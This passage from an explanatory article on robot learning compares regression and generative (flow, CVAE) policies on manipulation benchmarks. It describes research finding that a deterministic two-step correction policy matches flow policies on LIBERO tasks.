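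Meta-World gives the weakest support for regression, which ranked sixth of the seven policies. The best policy was a CVAE with a learned prior, and the worst was the flow policy. If the ability to represent several behaviours decided performance, the flow policy should also have done well. The CVAE's advantage may come from something else, such as the extra layers that feed the code into its decoder.

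A regression policy can also vary its behaviour without a code or noise. On BlockPush, it pushed either block first about equally often. Pan and colleagues ran policies 1,000 times in the simulated kitchen and found that a regression policy completed the subtasks in about as many orders as a flow policy. Small differences in the starting position can change the order it follows.

### Where the advantage of generative policies comes from

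Generative policies clearly beat regression in only a few cases. Pan and colleagues tested whether several behaviours explained these cases by looking for states where a flow policy's actions should split into distinct groups. On Push-T, for example, a robot on the T-shaped block's axis of symmetry can go round either side. Different noise samples still produced a single cluster of actions, and on Push-T all of them went to the same side.

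They then built a policy that keeps the repeated computation of a flow policy but doesn't try to learn a distribution. It works in two steps:

1. The network predicts an action from the observation alone.
2. The same network receives 0.9 times that prediction and produces a corrected action.

In training, the second step receives 0.9 times the recorded action plus a little noise, and both steps use squared error. The policy uses no noise at run time, so the same observation always leads to the same action.

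This policy essentially matched the flow policies. On a set of long LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. It needed both noise and two steps to do this. With noise but only one step, it did no better than regression, and with two steps but no noise, it did worse.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the corrections keep actions closer to those that experts take in nearby states, which helps once the robot has drifted slightly off course. In a task that requires hanging a tool precisely, the flow and two-step policies stayed closer to these expert actions after small disturbances than the regression policy did, although all three had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. No one yet knows why the corrections have this effect.

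Datres and colleagues say their own benchmark results are consistent with this account. Neither group has shown that the account holds for large real-robot datasets, in which many people demonstrate many tasks and conflicting choices may be more common.
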